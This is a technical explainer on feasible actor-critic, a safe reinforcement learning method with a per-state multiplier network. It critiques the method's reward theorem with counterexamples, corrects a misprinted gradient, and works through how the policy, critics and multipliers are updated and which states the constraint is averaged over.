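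The claim has the inequality backwards, and Theorem 8 is enough to refute it. If every statewise-safe policy also meets the average constraint, the average constraint allows all of those policies and usually more. The best policy under the average constraint therefore earns at least as much as the best statewise-safe policy. The two earn the same only when some best policy under the average constraint keeps every start within the limit. In the two-state example, the statewise optimum earns 14 and the average-constrained optimum earns 15.2.

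Two separate states do not form a convex set, so this example arguably violates the theorem's assumptions. To avoid that objection, let the starting state s be drawn uniformly between 0 and 4. The policy chooses a speed x for each s, the reward value is 8x − x², the cost value is s + x, and the limit is 6. The reward value is concave, and the cost value is linear and therefore convex. Choosing x = 0 gives a cost value of at most 4, so Slater's condition holds in every state.

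Under the average constraint, the agent can drive at speed 4 from every start. The mean cost value is then 2 + 4 = 6, which equals the limit, and the reward value is 16, the highest possible. Under the statewise constraint, an agent that starts at s > 2 must slow to speed 6 − s, and its reward value drops to 16 − (s − 2)². The average drop over all starts is 2/3, so the best average reward value under this constraint is about 15.33.

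### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof works with losses, so lower numbers are better and the claim becomes that the statewise loss is no higher than the average-constrained loss. For each state it defines G(λ, s) as the lowest value of −v(s) + λ(v_C(s) − d) that any policy can reach. It then argues that

loss under the average constraint ≥ max G(λ, mean state) ≥ E[max G(λ, s)] ≥ loss under the statewise constraint

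where each maximum is over λ. In the example with s between 0 and 4, the mean state is 2 and the four numbers are −16, −16, −15.33 and −15.33. The middle inequality would need −16 to be at least −15.33, so it fails.

That inequality relies on Jensen's inequality for a concave function, under which the value at the average is at least the average of the values. The function max G(λ, s) would therefore have to be concave in s. In the example it is convex, since it equals −16 up to s = 2 and −16 + (s − 2)² beyond that.

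Ma and colleagues derive the concavity from their Lemma 10, which states that minimising a jointly convex function of two variables over one of them gives a concave function of the other. The standard result is that this gives a convex function, as *Convexity Under Operators* (2025) sets out. For instance, x² + y² is jointly convex, and minimising it over y leaves x², which is convex. To prove the general result, take the y that minimises the function at each of two points x₁ and x₂. At any weighted average of x₁ and x₂, joint convexity means that the same weighted average of the two y values gives a value no higher than that weighted average of the two minimum values. The minimum over y at that point is no higher than this value, so the resulting function is convex.

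The error may come from confusing concavity in the multiplier with concavity in the state. For each policy, −v(s) + λ(v_C(s) − d) is a straight line in λ, and the minimum of straight lines is concave. So G is always concave in λ, but it need not be concave in the state.

Ma and colleagues use the lemma again to show that the function stays concave in s after the maximum over λ, but this step has a separate fault. Maximising over one variable is guaranteed to preserve concavity only if the function is jointly concave in both variables. In the example, G(λ, s) = −16 + λ(s − 2) − λ²/4 is concave in λ and linear in s, but the product λs stops it from being jointly concave.

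The theorem still fails when the lemma is corrected. With convexity in place of concavity, Jensen's inequality makes max G(λ, mean state) a lower bound on E[max G(λ, s)]. It is also a lower bound on the average-constrained loss, so the argument does not determine which loss is larger. The statewise loss is at least as high, because a single multiplier is a constant function λ(s) and maximising over all functions gives a loss at least as high as maximising over constants. Under strong duality, this again means that the statewise optimum has no higher return than the average-constrained optimum.

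A further difficulty is that Lemma 13 treats each initial state as if it had its own best policy. It states that a policy with unlimited capacity can minimise the average loss by minimising the loss from each initial state separately. This worked for A and B because the agent made a separate choice in each state, but episodes that begin in different states often pass through the same state later.

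Suppose that roads from A and B meet at a junction, and the agent's only decision is its speed x there. The reward value is 8x − x² from either start. The cost value is x from A and x + 4 from B, because the road from B carries an unavoidable cost of 4 before the junction. With a limit of 6 on the cost value, an agent from A would do best at speed 4 and an agent from B at speed 2, for a mean reward of 14. But the policy receives only the junction as input, so it must choose the same speed for both. The highest speed that is safe from B is 2, which gives a reward of 12. A larger network would not help, since its input would still be the same for both starts. The average constraint allows speed 4 here, with a mean cost value of 6 and a reward of 16, so the gap between the two constraints is wider than one would expect from Lemma 13.

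### What survives of the reward claim

By definition, the statewise optimum does earn the most reward among policies that keep every initial state within the limit. A designer who has only a single multiplier can raise it, or tighten the average limit, until the worst start is safe. The resulting policy is statewise-safe, so it can earn at most as much as the statewise optimum. In the two-state example it earns 13.78, and the statewise optimum earns 14. This is a weaker claim than Theorem 9, but it matters to anyone who needs safety from every start, since they cannot use a policy that leaves B at 8.4.

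When some initial states are infeasible, the two sets of policies are no longer nested and either method can earn more. Suppose state A still has cost value x, but B is replaced by a state with cost value 10 + x. No policy can bring this below 10, so B is infeasible with a limit of 6. The average constraint requires ½x_A + ½(10 + x_B) ≤ 6, so the two speeds can add up to at most 2. The best choice is speed 1 in each state, which gives a mean reward of 7. The unavoidable harm in B forces the agent to go slowly in A, even though full speed there would be within the limit.

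A statewise policy of the kind that Ma and colleagues describe drives at speed 4 in A and stands still in B, where that is the safest action. Its rewards are 16 and 0, with a mean of 8, so it earns more than the average-constrained policy in this example. But its mean cost value is ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7, which breaks the average limit. It earns more because the statewise problem, unlike the average-constrained one, does not count the harm from B against A.

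The experiments in the same paper do not support a general reward guarantee either. Feasible actor-critic earned less reward than all three baselines in both safe-exploration tasks, which Ma and colleagues call a reasonable sacrifice of performance. It earned more than the baselines on the speed-limit tasks, but the methods differ in their base algorithm as well as their multiplier, so that result can be explained without Theorem 9.

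There seems to be no published correction of Theorem 9. The third version of the paper, dated 15 June 2021, contains the theorem and repeats its claim in the conclusion. Yu and colleagues, who include several of the same authors, do not make this claim for their own method. They argue instead that a method with a larger feasible region can earn more reward than one with an overly cautious region, which is consistent with the point about larger and smaller sets of policies. When Zhang and colleagues restate the problem in 2026, the advantage they claim for statewise constraints over the average constraint is a more rigorous definition of safety.

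### Optimal solutions and actual training

Theorems 7, 8 and 9 concern exact solutions. Ma and colleagues do not prove that training reaches an exact solution, and they report that alternating updates of the policy and the multiplier converge poorly in practice.

Yu and colleagues do prove convergence for a method that keeps the statewise multiplier but limits the worst future violation instead of the cost value. Their algorithm converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, meaning that no small change to the policy improves it. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, smooth networks, and step sizes that shrink at different rates. The critics must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that the slower parts are effectively fixed while each faster one settles. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may be strict and idealised,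 and that they had to simplify the method to apply it to large, continuous problems.

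## How are the policy, the critics and the multiplier network updated?

Feasible actor-critic trains five neural networks together: the policy, two critics that estimate reward, one critic that estimates cost, and the multiplier network. Ma and colleagues built it on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018. They kept SAC's treatment of reward and added the cost critic and the multiplier network.

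### Soft actor-critic

In SAC, the policy gives a probability to each possible action, and the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The objective is

maximise E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − α log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

The term −log π(a|s) is large when the agent takes an action that the policy makes unlikely. Its average over actions drawn from the policy is the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness. The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. The documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, describes this trade-off between return and entropy as a major difference between SAC and common algorithms. CleanRL's *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)*, a guide to another implementation, describes the entropy bonus as built-in exploration that depends on the state. Exploration also helps with safety, because the car must sometimes brake early for the critics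 to learn that early braking is safe.

Training moves the policy toward actions with a high estimated value, so it tends to find the ones that a critic overestimates. SAC therefore trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate, since both critics are less likely to overestimate the same action than one critic alone.

### Collecting data and training the critics

In each iteration, the agent acts and adds transitions (s, a, r, c, s′) to a replay buffer of up to 500,000, and the algorithm then takes gradient steps on random batches of 256 transitions. Ma and colleagues ran these two stages in parallel, with four processes collecting experience, four storing it and four computing gradients.

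Every gradient step updates all three critics. For the reward critics, the target is the usual one in SAC: the reward, plus γ times the lower of the two estimates at the next state, with the entropy bonus included. The cost critic has the loss

J(Q_C) = E[ ½ (Q_C(s,a) − (c + γ Q̄_C(s′,a′)))² ]

where c is the cost of the stored step, s′ is the state that followed it, and a′ is an action that the current policy would take in s′. Q̄_C is a target network, a copy of the cost critic that changes slowly, so that the critic is not chasing a target that moves with its own latest update. The difference inside the square is the Bellman error, the gap between the critic's estimate and the cost just observed plus the discounted estimate of what comes next. The loss has no entropy term, so Q_C remains an estimate of discounted cost that the algorithm can compare directly with the limit d.

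The gradient of this loss is

(Q_C(s,a) − (c + γ Q̄_C(s′,a′))) ∇Q_C(s,a)

Ma and colleagues give the correct loss, but their gradient has Q̄_C(s,a) where it should have Q̄_C(s′,a′). A program that used the misprinted gradient would settle where Q_C = c + γQ_C, so Q_C = c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 0 for any safe step (c = 0) and 100 for any unsafe one (c = 1), so a car heading for a wall would have a cost value of zero until it hit the wall.

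For example, suppose a step is safe, the critic's estimate for it is 6, and the target network gives 8 at the next state. The correct target is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, so the update raises the estimate. If the target network gives 6 at the current state, the misprinted target is 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, and the update lowers the estimate.

Feasible actor-critic has a second critic for reward but not for cost. The policy is trained to favor actions with low estimated cost, so it tends to choose those whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost value of 7, the limit is 6, and the critic estimates their values as 8 and 5.5. The policy shifts towards the second action, and the multiplier for that state falls, even though both actions are over the limit.

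The loop ends by updating the target networks. Each target weight moves 0.5% of the way towards its counterpart in the trained network, so it takes about 138 updates to close half of a gap between them. The algorithm keeps target networks for the three critics and the policy, but not for the multiplier network, so the policy's next update uses the latest multipliers.

### The policy and the temperature

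The policy minimises

J(π) = E_s E_a[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a) + λ(s)(Q_C(s,a) − d) ]

with the states s drawn from the replay buffer and the actions a drawn from the current policy. The first two terms are the SAC loss, which favours random actions with high reward values. The third adds the state's own penalty for an estimated cost value above the limit. The formula has a single Q, whereas SAC implementations normally use the lower of the two reward estimates. OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, does so in its version of SAC with a scalar multiplier, which has almost the same policy loss with one λ for all states.

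To compute the gradient, SAC writes the action as a function of the state and random noise, a = f(ε; s). A small change in the policy's weights then moves the action by a known amount, and the critics' gradients give the resulting change in the reward and cost values. The update moves the action in the direction that raises Q(s,a) − λ(s) Q_C(s,a), with an adjustment for entropy.

As with a scalar multiplier, the limit d drops out of this gradient and affects the policy only through the multiplier. If λ(s) is zero, cost has no effect on the policy update in that state, even when the cost value is just below the limit or already above it. Cost starts to affect the update only after the multiplier network has been updated to raise λ(s) in response to the violation.

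The size of λ(s) also depends on the units of reward, so the same multiplier can mean different things in different tasks. Ma and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.2 in tasks where a robot walks under a speed limit, and left it unchanged in tasks where an agent avoids obstacles. In the example with two starting states, multiplying the reward by 0.2 would cut the multiplier B needs from 4/3 to about 0.27 without changing the best speed.

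Whenever the algorithm updates the policy, it also adjusts the temperature α. Ma and colleagues set SAC's target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −2 for a robot with two motors. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) α rises when the policy's entropy is below the target, which increases the reward for randomness, and falls when the entropy is above it. This is dual ascent on a scalar multiplier for the constraint that entropy must be at least the target. Feasible actor-critic therefore trains one multiplier for randomness, shared by all states, and a separate multiplier for cost in each state.

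### The multiplier network

The multiplier network takes the policy's loss and tries to increase it. The only part of the loss that depends on the network is

J(λ) = E_s E_a[ λ(s)(Q_C(s,a) − d) ]

and the gradient for one sampled state is

(Q_C(s,a) − d) ∇λ(s)

where ∇λ(s) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its own weights. The algorithm adds a small multiple of this gradient to the weights, so it performs dual ascent through the network. The action comes from the current policy and not from the buffer, so Q_C(s,a) is a one-sample estimate of v_C(s) for the policy that is being trained.

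An algorithm with a scalar multiplier can update it without using the cost critic. OmniSafe, for example, updates its scalar multiplier from the total cost incurred in recent episodes. There is no equivalent measurement for each state, since an agent with continuous states almost never visits exactly the same state twice. The multiplier network therefore relies on the cost critic, and any error in the critic's estimate affects both the multiplier and the policy.

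### One step on three states

Suppose a batch has three states with cost values of 4, 8.4 and 6, where 8.4 is the value state B had under the average constraint. The limit is 6, the current multiplier is 0.8 in each state, and the step size is 0.2. Subtracting the limit from the cost values gives −2, 2.4 and 0, with a mean of 0.133.

With a scalar multiplier, dual ascent uses the mean excess, so λ rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.133 ≈ 0.827 for every state. With a separate multiplier for each state, the multiplier changes by 0.2 times that state's own excess. (Averaging over the batch would also divide each of these changes by three, which a step size three times as large would undo.)

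| Cost value | Excess | Scalar multiplier | Separate multipliers | Network with two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 0.827 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.827 | 0.8 | 1.84 |
| 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.827 | 1.28 | 2.8 |

The scalar multiplier barely changes because the slack in one state cancels most of the violation in another. If the 8.4 were 7.9, the mean excess would be slightly negative and the scalar multiplier would fall, even though one state would still be 32% over its limit. With separate multipliers, the penalty halves where there is slack and rises by 60% where there is a violation.

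A network cannot make these changes independently, as the last column shows. Suppose the states lie on a line at positions s = 0, 1 and 2, in order of cost value, and the network is λ(s) = w₀ + w₁s, starting with w₀ = 0.8 and w₁ = 0. The gradient of λ(s) is 1 for w₀ and s for w₁, so the step adds 0.2 × (−2 + 0 + 2.4) = 0.08 to w₀ and 0.2 × (2 × 2.4) = 0.96 to w₁. The multiplier for the state with slack rises to 0.88 when it should have fallen to 0.4. The multiplier for the state at its limit more than doubles when it should have stayed the same, and the multiplier for the state that violates the limit rises by about four times as much as it should.

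The real multiplier network has two hidden layers of 256 units each, so it can separate states far better than a straight line can. But it still shares weights between states. Zhang and colleagues argue that this sharing makes the network's gradients distort the size of the dual step, so they train their own multiplier network by regression towards a computed target.

### Keeping the multipliers non-negative

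Without the floor at zero in dual ascent, the multiplier for the state with a cost value of 4 would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, then to 0, then to −0.4, if that cost value did not change. The negative multiplier would then reward the policy for increasing cost until the cost value reached the limit of 6, so every state would have to meet the limit exactly.

Ma and colleagues do not explain how they keep the multiplier from going below zero. Neither their loss nor their pseudocode clips it, and their table of settings lists the output layer as "linear", which allows negative values. But the table has one entry for all the networks, and it omits the tanh function that the policy applies to its output to keep actions within bounds. The multiplier network may also have had a final transformation that the table omits. Their trained agents had rates of unsafe steps well below the limit, which would be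 surprising if negative multipliers had been pushing the cost up.

Ma and colleagues' multiplier network most likely uses softplus, log(1 + eˣ), as its output function, which turns any number x into a positive one. They list the starting multiplier for one of their scalar baselines as softplus(0), although they give its value as 0.268 instead of 0.693. Yu and colleagues use softplus for the multiplier network and a linear output for the other networks. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares its method with feasible actor-critic, does the same. Ma and colleagues have released their code, which is a better source for the output function than the table for anyone reproducing their results.

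Softplus, unlike the max(0, x) of Bohez and colleagues, always has a positive slope, so a violation can still raise a multiplier that is close to zero. Recovery can be slow, however. At x = −5, the multiplier and its slope are both about 0.007, so a violation has less than a hundredth of the effect that it has on a large multiplier. Softplus also never returns exactly zero, so reading feasibility from the multiplier requires a second cut-off, below which a multiplier counts as zero.

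### How often and how fast each part learns

Alternating updates tend to oscillate because a multiplier accumulates past violations. Suppose the cost value in state B is 8.4 and the policy takes five multiplier updates to respond. With a step size of 0.2, λ(B) rises by 0.48 each time and goes from 0.8 to 3.2. The best response to a multiplier of 3.2 is to stand still, so the agent becomes far too cautious and stays that way until enough updates with the cost value below its limit have brought the multiplier back down. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that uses control theory to explain this as the build-up of an integral term.

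They updated the multiplier more slowly to reduce the problem. The table gives their settings, with update intervals counted in gradient steps. All learning rates fall linearly over training.

| Part | Learning rate, start to end | Interval, speed-limit tasks | Interval, obstacle tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| Policy | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 4 |
| Temperature | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 4 |
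| Multiplier network | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 12 |

In both sets of tasks, the policy gets three updates for every update of the multiplier network, and the critics get six or twelve. As in TD3, the policy gets fewer updates than the critics so that each policy update uses better critic estimates. The separate interval for the multiplier comes from work on training two networks with opposing objectives.

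Yu and colleagues' convergence proof, in which the multiplier learns slowest, requires the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's to shrink towards zero. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, it also requires each sequence of step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that learning never stalls, and a finite sum of squares, so that noise averages out.

In the settings of Ma and colleagues, the multiplier network's learning rate rises from 1.7 to 5 times the policy's, the opposite of what the theory assumes. The policy is updated three times for each update of the multiplier network, so it learns faster for about the first 95% of training, and then the multiplier network does. This comparison is rough, because equal learning rates do not produce equal changes in behaviour. The 2023 comparison is closer to the theory. Its learning rates start at 10⁻³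 for the critics, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the multiplier. All three fall linearly to zero, so their order is right but their ratios stay constant.

All the networks in feasible actor-critic use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent typical size. If every excess over the safety limit doubled in every batch, Adam would change the multiplier network by roughly the same amount. The update is therefore not quite dual ascent, in which the step is proportional to the excess. The relative sizes of the excesses within a batch still affect the step, as does a sudden increase.

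The other stabilising choice was to leave the multiplier network untrained until the estimated cost value gets close to the limit, though Ma and colleagues do not say how close. They probably did this because a new critic gives estimates near zero, whatever the true cost. With a limit of 10, the estimated excess is then about −10 in every state, and training would lower every multiplier towards its minimum when the policy is most dangerous. OmniSafe also delays training its scalar multiplier, but for a fixed number of epochs.

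Ma and colleagues report that these measures made training much more stable, but they did not publish runs without them, so how much each one helped is unknown. They also say that the method still oscillates and remains sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated.

### From a 10% rate of unsafe steps to a limit of 10

In the obstacle tasks, the limit of 10 stands for the rule that at most 10% of steps may be unsafe. With evenly spread unsafe steps, each step has an expected cost of 0.1. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum is

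d = 0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = 0.1 × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and N = 1000, γᴺ is about 0.00004, so they ignore it and get d = 0.1/0.01 = 10. The approximation is poor for short episodes. With N = 100, γᴺ is 0.37 and the correct limit is 6.3, so a limit of 10 would allow a rate of nearly 16%.

The assumption of even spacing matters more, because discounting gives early harm much more weight than late harm. An agent that is unsafe for the first 11 steps and safe for the other 989 has a cost value of 10.5 at the start of the episode, so it breaks the limit even though only 1.1% of its steps are unsafe. An agent that is safe for the first 230 steps and unsafe for the other 770 meets the limit with 77% of its steps unsafe, for the same reason that a crash 230 steps ahead met it.

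The second agent would satisfy a limit that applied only to initial states. But at step 230 it is in a state with a cost value of nearly 100, and if the batch includes such states, the dual step raises their multipliers sharply. The protection the limit gives therefore depends on which states the multiplier network trains on.

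## Which states should the multiplier's objective be averaged over?

The theory of feasible actor-critic averages the statewise Lagrangian over initial states, but its code averages the policy and multiplier losses over the replay buffer, which holds every state visited in recent episodes. Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise average the Lagrangian over initial states but average the multiplier update printed beneath it over the buffer. Their own algorithm, SAC-ALaM, also trains on the buffer, as does the version of feasible actor-critic that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built for SafeRL-Kit in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*. TRPO-FAC, the version in *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that builds seven safety methods on TRPO, instead averages over the states that the current policy visits.

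| States in the average | Where this choice appears | Constraint that follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Theory of feasible actor-critic | Cost value within the limit at each feasible start |
| States the current policy visits | TRPO-FAC | Cost value within the limit all along the current policy's episodes |
| States in the replay buffer | Feasible actor-critic in practice, SafeRL-Kit, SAC-ALaM | Cost value within the limit wherever recent policies have been |

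If each state had its own action and multiplier, the proportions of states in the average would cancel, as they did for rare starts in Theorem 7. Only the set of states included would matter, because it determines which constraints exist. When networks share weights across states, the proportions matter too.

### Initial states

Averaging over initial states enforces exactly the constraint in the statewise problem. Of the two agents at the end of the previous section, the one that becomes unsafe only after 230 steps meets the limit of 10 at its initial state, so no multiplier rises. The one that is unsafe for only its first 11 steps exceeds the limit at its initial state, so its multiplier rises.

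Initial states are also scarce, because each episode supplies only one. Ma and colleagues' buffer has room for 500 full episodes, so it contains about 500 initial states. A random batch contains 0.26 of them on average, and most batches contain none. A program that followed the theory would keep initial states in a separate list and draw its batches from there, which takes almost no extra memory or computation. An initial state that occurs once in 1,000 episodes would still be missing from a list of the latest 500 about 61% of the time. Its multiplier would then depend on what the network had learned from similar initial states.

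The agent cannot remove an infeasible initial state from this average, because the environment keeps sampling it whatever the policy does. The designer can sometimes exclude such states, as in the braking task.

### States that the current policy visits

When the average covers the current policy's whole episodes, there is a constraint at every step. The agent that turns unsafe after 230 steps is now over the limit in 989 of its 1,000 states, starting with the second. The agent that is unsafe at the beginning is over the limit only in its first state, which has a weight of 1 in 1,000 in an equal-weight average over visited states. The two averages therefore rank the agents differently.

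In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues weight the state at step t by γᵗ when averaging, following policy gradient theory. With γ = 0.99, half the total weight falls on the first 69 steps, and the state at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of the first state. Multipliers for hazards that appear only late in an episode would therefore get very little training.

Constraints on every visited state can also be violated by unlucky outcomes that a limit on the start state allows. Suppose 5% of the episodes from some start skid on ice into a state with a cost value of 100, and the other 95% are harmless. The cost value of the start is at most 5, which meets a limit of 10. The state after the skid exceeds the limit, and if no action there can lower its cost value enough, its multiplier grows without bound. A method that constrains visited states therefore has to handle the infeasible states that can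 follow a feasible start.

The policy can remove a state's constraint by never entering that state. This is reasonable in itself, because a car need not be safe on a road it never takes. But the multiplier network stops receiving data about a hazard as soon as the policy learns to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues identify this as one cause of instability, because a change of policy shifts the training data and the network loses valid penalties for states that are still dangerous.

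The two-weight network from the previous section, λ(s) = w₀ + w₁s, shows how this happens. Suppose s = 2 is hazardous and the policy has learned to stay at s = 0, where the cost value is 2 below the limit. With a step size of 0.2, the next update lowers w₀ by 0.4, which also lowers the multiplier at s = 2 by 0.4, although nothing has changed there. After enough such updates, the penalty becomes too weak and the policy returns to the hazard.

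TRPO makes this worse for rare states because it discards its data after each policy update. A start state that occurs once in 1,000 episodes trains its multiplier in one batch and then not again until it recurs.

### GUARD's printed objective

In the notation used here, the penalty that Zhao and colleagues print for TRPO-FAC is

E[ λ(s)(C(π) − d) ], with s drawn from the states that the policy visits

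The statewise Lagrangian has v_C(s) where this formula has C(π), the average over all starts. C(π) does not depend on s, so it comes out of the average:

E[ λ(s)(C(π) − d) ] = (C(π) − d) × E[λ(s)]

The policy's objective then contains only the mean of the multipliers, so the method is equivalent to using a single scalar multiplier, however many parameters the network has. For example, if the policy visits safe and dangerous states equally often, a network that outputs 0 in safe states and 2 in dangerous ones has the same effect as one that outputs 1 everywhere.

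The multiplier's update changes in the same way. Its gradient is (C(π) − d) × E[∇λ(s)], so the update uses the same violation for every sampled state. If the three states from the previous section, with cost values of 4, 6 and 8.4 and a limit of 6, are the only starts and are equally likely, C(π) is 6.133. With a step size of 0.2, each state's own multiplier would rise from 0.8 to 0.827, just as the scalar multiplier did. This includes the state with a cost value of 4, which is well under the limit.

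A program could mix the two forms, using λ(s) to weight each state's own cost in the policy update while training the multiplier network on the common violation. The policy would then respond to differences between the multipliers, but those differences would come from the network's random initial weights and from how its shared weights happen to change during training, and would not indicate which states are dangerous.

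The formula may be a notation error. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as a way to enforce constraints on individual states and call its objective "statewise", which fits v_C(s) but not C(π). The benchmark's code is public, so readers can check which of the two quantities produced TRPO-FAC's scores before using them as evidence about statewise multipliers.

### States in the replay buffer

The buffer contains states visited by the current policy and earlier ones, so the constraint also covers states the agent no longer visits. This is an advantage over on-policy data. After the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, the hazard's states stay in Ma and colleagues' buffer for another 500 episodes, and the multiplier keeps training on them.

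The buffer also reuses rare states. If the algorithm takes one gradient step per environment step and updates the multiplier network on every twelfth, as in the obstacle tasks, each stored transition is used in about 21 multiplier updates before newer data replace it. A starting state that occurs once in 1,000 episodes is in the buffer about 39% of the time, and the multiplier network trains on it repeatedly while it is there.

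The drawback is that old policies were usually worse, and their mistakes left infeasible states in the data. Suppose an untrained car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s and never brakes. The starting state is feasible because the car needs only 10 metres to stop. The car hits the obstacle after five seconds and is too close to stop during the last second, so a fifth of the episode's states are infeasible. An average over initial states would include none of them.

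Ma and colleagues warn that continuing to optimise infeasible initial states damages performance, and the same reasoning applies to infeasible states in the buffer. Zhang and colleagues write in the SafeRL-Kit paper that methods of this type have numerical problems when multipliers tend to infinity in critically dangerous states. These states can also raise the multipliers of other states, because all states share the network's weights. Suppose the limit is 10, and 2% of the states in a batch have a cost value of 100 while the other 98% have a cost value of 9. The mean excess is 0.02 × 90 − 0.98 × 1 = 0.82. A weight that raises all outputs equally, such as w₀ in the small network, therefore increases, although 98% of the states are under the limit. A large network can learn to separate the two groups, but until it does, the agent is too cautious in safe states because of crashes that an earlier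 policy caused.

### Which multiplier should an action carry?

The choice of states also affects how the policy should learn, and resampling the data does not correct for this. The derivation below starts from the definitions and the standard policy gradient, and does not come from Ma and colleagues or another paper.

With a scalar multiplier, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. The action value in that problem is Q(s,a) − λQ_C(s,a), and a policy step that raises this value in each visited state is a correct step for the whole episode. Some algorithms rely on this directly, such as RCPO, which Zhang and colleagues cite as adding the weighted cost to the reward signal.

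Now give each initial state s₀ its own multiplier. The statewise Lagrangian becomes

E[ v(s₀) − λ(s₀)(v_C(s₀) − d) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λ(s₀)cₜ) ] + E[ λ(s₀) ] d

Every cost in the episode, early or late, has the weight λ(s₀), because each one counts towards the cost value of the start. An action at step t should therefore raise

Q(sₜ,aₜ) − λ(s₀) Q_C(sₜ,aₜ)

The practical update raises

Q(sₜ,aₜ) − λ(sₜ) Q_C(sₜ,aₜ)

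with the multiplier of the state that the agent is in now. The two agree at the first step of an episode, and afterwards only where the two multipliers happen to be equal.

Episodes from different starts can reach the same state, where the policy must treat them the same. The correct weight on cost in that state is therefore the average of the starts' multipliers, weighted by how often (with discounting) episodes from each start reach it. In the junction example from the section on theory, driving at speed x gives a cost value of x from A and x + 4 from B, and the best safe speed is 2. The reward slope at that speed is 8 − 2 × 2 = 4, so the weight on cost at the junction has to be 4. The constraint at A is slack, so λ(A) = 0, and the average is 4 when λ(B) = 8. The practical update uses the junction's own multiplier instead. At speed 4, the cost value from the junction is 4, which is under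 the limit of 6, so that multiplier is zero. The agent therefore drives at 4, and its cost value from B is 8, which is over the limit.

Extending the constraints to all visited states does not remove the mismatch. A cost at step t belongs to the cost value of every state that the episode has passed through, so each of those states' multipliers should bear on it. With GUARD's weighting by γᵗ, and with v_C(s) in the formula, the correct weight on the cost at step t is

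λ(s₀) + λ(s₁) + … + λ(sₜ)

up to a constant factor that the multipliers can absorb. The practical update keeps only the last term. It would be correct if each action affected only the constraint of the state in which the agent takes it.

An implementation could get closer to the theory by storing the episode's initial state with each transition and using that initial state's multiplier in the policy update. This would still be approximate with a replay buffer, because the initial states paired with a stored state reflect how older policies reached it.

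### A two-step example

Suppose an episode has two steps and no discounting. In the starting state, s₀, the agent has no choice and incurs a cost of 3. In the next state, s₁, it chooses a number y, incurs a cost of y, and earns a reward of 10y − y². The cost limit is 6.

Without a constraint the agent would choose y = 5, for a reward of 25. The start state's cost value is 3 + y, so staying within the limit requires y ≤ 3. The best choice is then y = 3, for a reward of 21. This choice maximises 10y − y² − λ(s₀)(3 + y − 6) only if the slope 10 − 2y − λ(s₀) is zero at y = 3, so λ(s₀) = 4.

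Dual ascent finds this answer if the penalty on the action in s₁ uses the start state's multiplier, λ(s₀). The best response is then y = 5 − λ(s₀)/2, and the excess at s₀ is 2 − λ(s₀)/2. With a step size of 0.2, λ(s₀) rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, and approaches 4.

The practical update trains on both states but uses λ(s₁) for the action in s₁. The cost value of s₁ is only y = 5, which is under the limit of 6, so λ(s₁) stays at zero and y stays at 5. The cost value of the start state s₀ stays at 8, which is 2 over the limit, so λ(s₀) rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 at every update. This has no effect because the agent makes no decision in s₀.

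| | Action uses λ(s₀) | Action uses λ(s₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the start | 4 | Rises without bound |
| Multiplier of the second state | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of y | 3 | 5 |
| Cost value of the start (limit 6) | 6 | 8 |
| Reward | 21 | 25 |

The start state is well within the constraint because y = 0 would give it a cost value of 3, so Slater's condition holds. Its multiplier still diverges. The cut-off of 2 that Ma and colleagues used in their obstacle tasks would wrongly mark the state as infeasible at the sixth update.

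The failure is milder when the agent can also cut the cost in the start state, say by z, up to 3, which lowers the reward by z². The best policy has z = 1 and y = 4, for a reward of 16 × 1.5 − 1 = 23. Under the practical update, the policy at s₁ still doesn't account for the start's limit, so the agent chooses y = 5 there. The start's multiplier rises to 4, which makes the agent choose z = 2 and brings the cost value down to 6. The agent is safe but earns only 21, because it has to offset the extra cost from s₁ in the start state.

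How far the cost can exceed the limit depends on how much unavoidable cost comes before the choice. With 0-or-1 costs, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10, a state whose successors all respect the limit has a cost value of at most 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so a single unsafe step puts it at most 0.9 over the limit. Ten unavoidable unsafe steps in a row could raise the starting state's cost value to 18.6, even if every state after them stayed within the limit.

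Generalisation may also hide the problem. Successive states of a robot are similar, and a smooth network gives similar states similar multipliers, so a rising λ(s₀) would also raise the multipliers of the next few states and slow the agent there. This helps only where the harmful decision comes soon after the violation, and the same spillover makes the agent too cautious elsewhere. Ma and colleagues do not compare the two updates in their experiments, so the size of the effect in their tasks is unknown.

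### Why a limit of zero avoids this failure

The example depends on s₁ having its own limit of 6. A cost of 5 from s₁ onward is within that limit because the 3 incurred earlier does not count. The example would not work with a limit of zero, because then no cost would be allowed before or after s₁.

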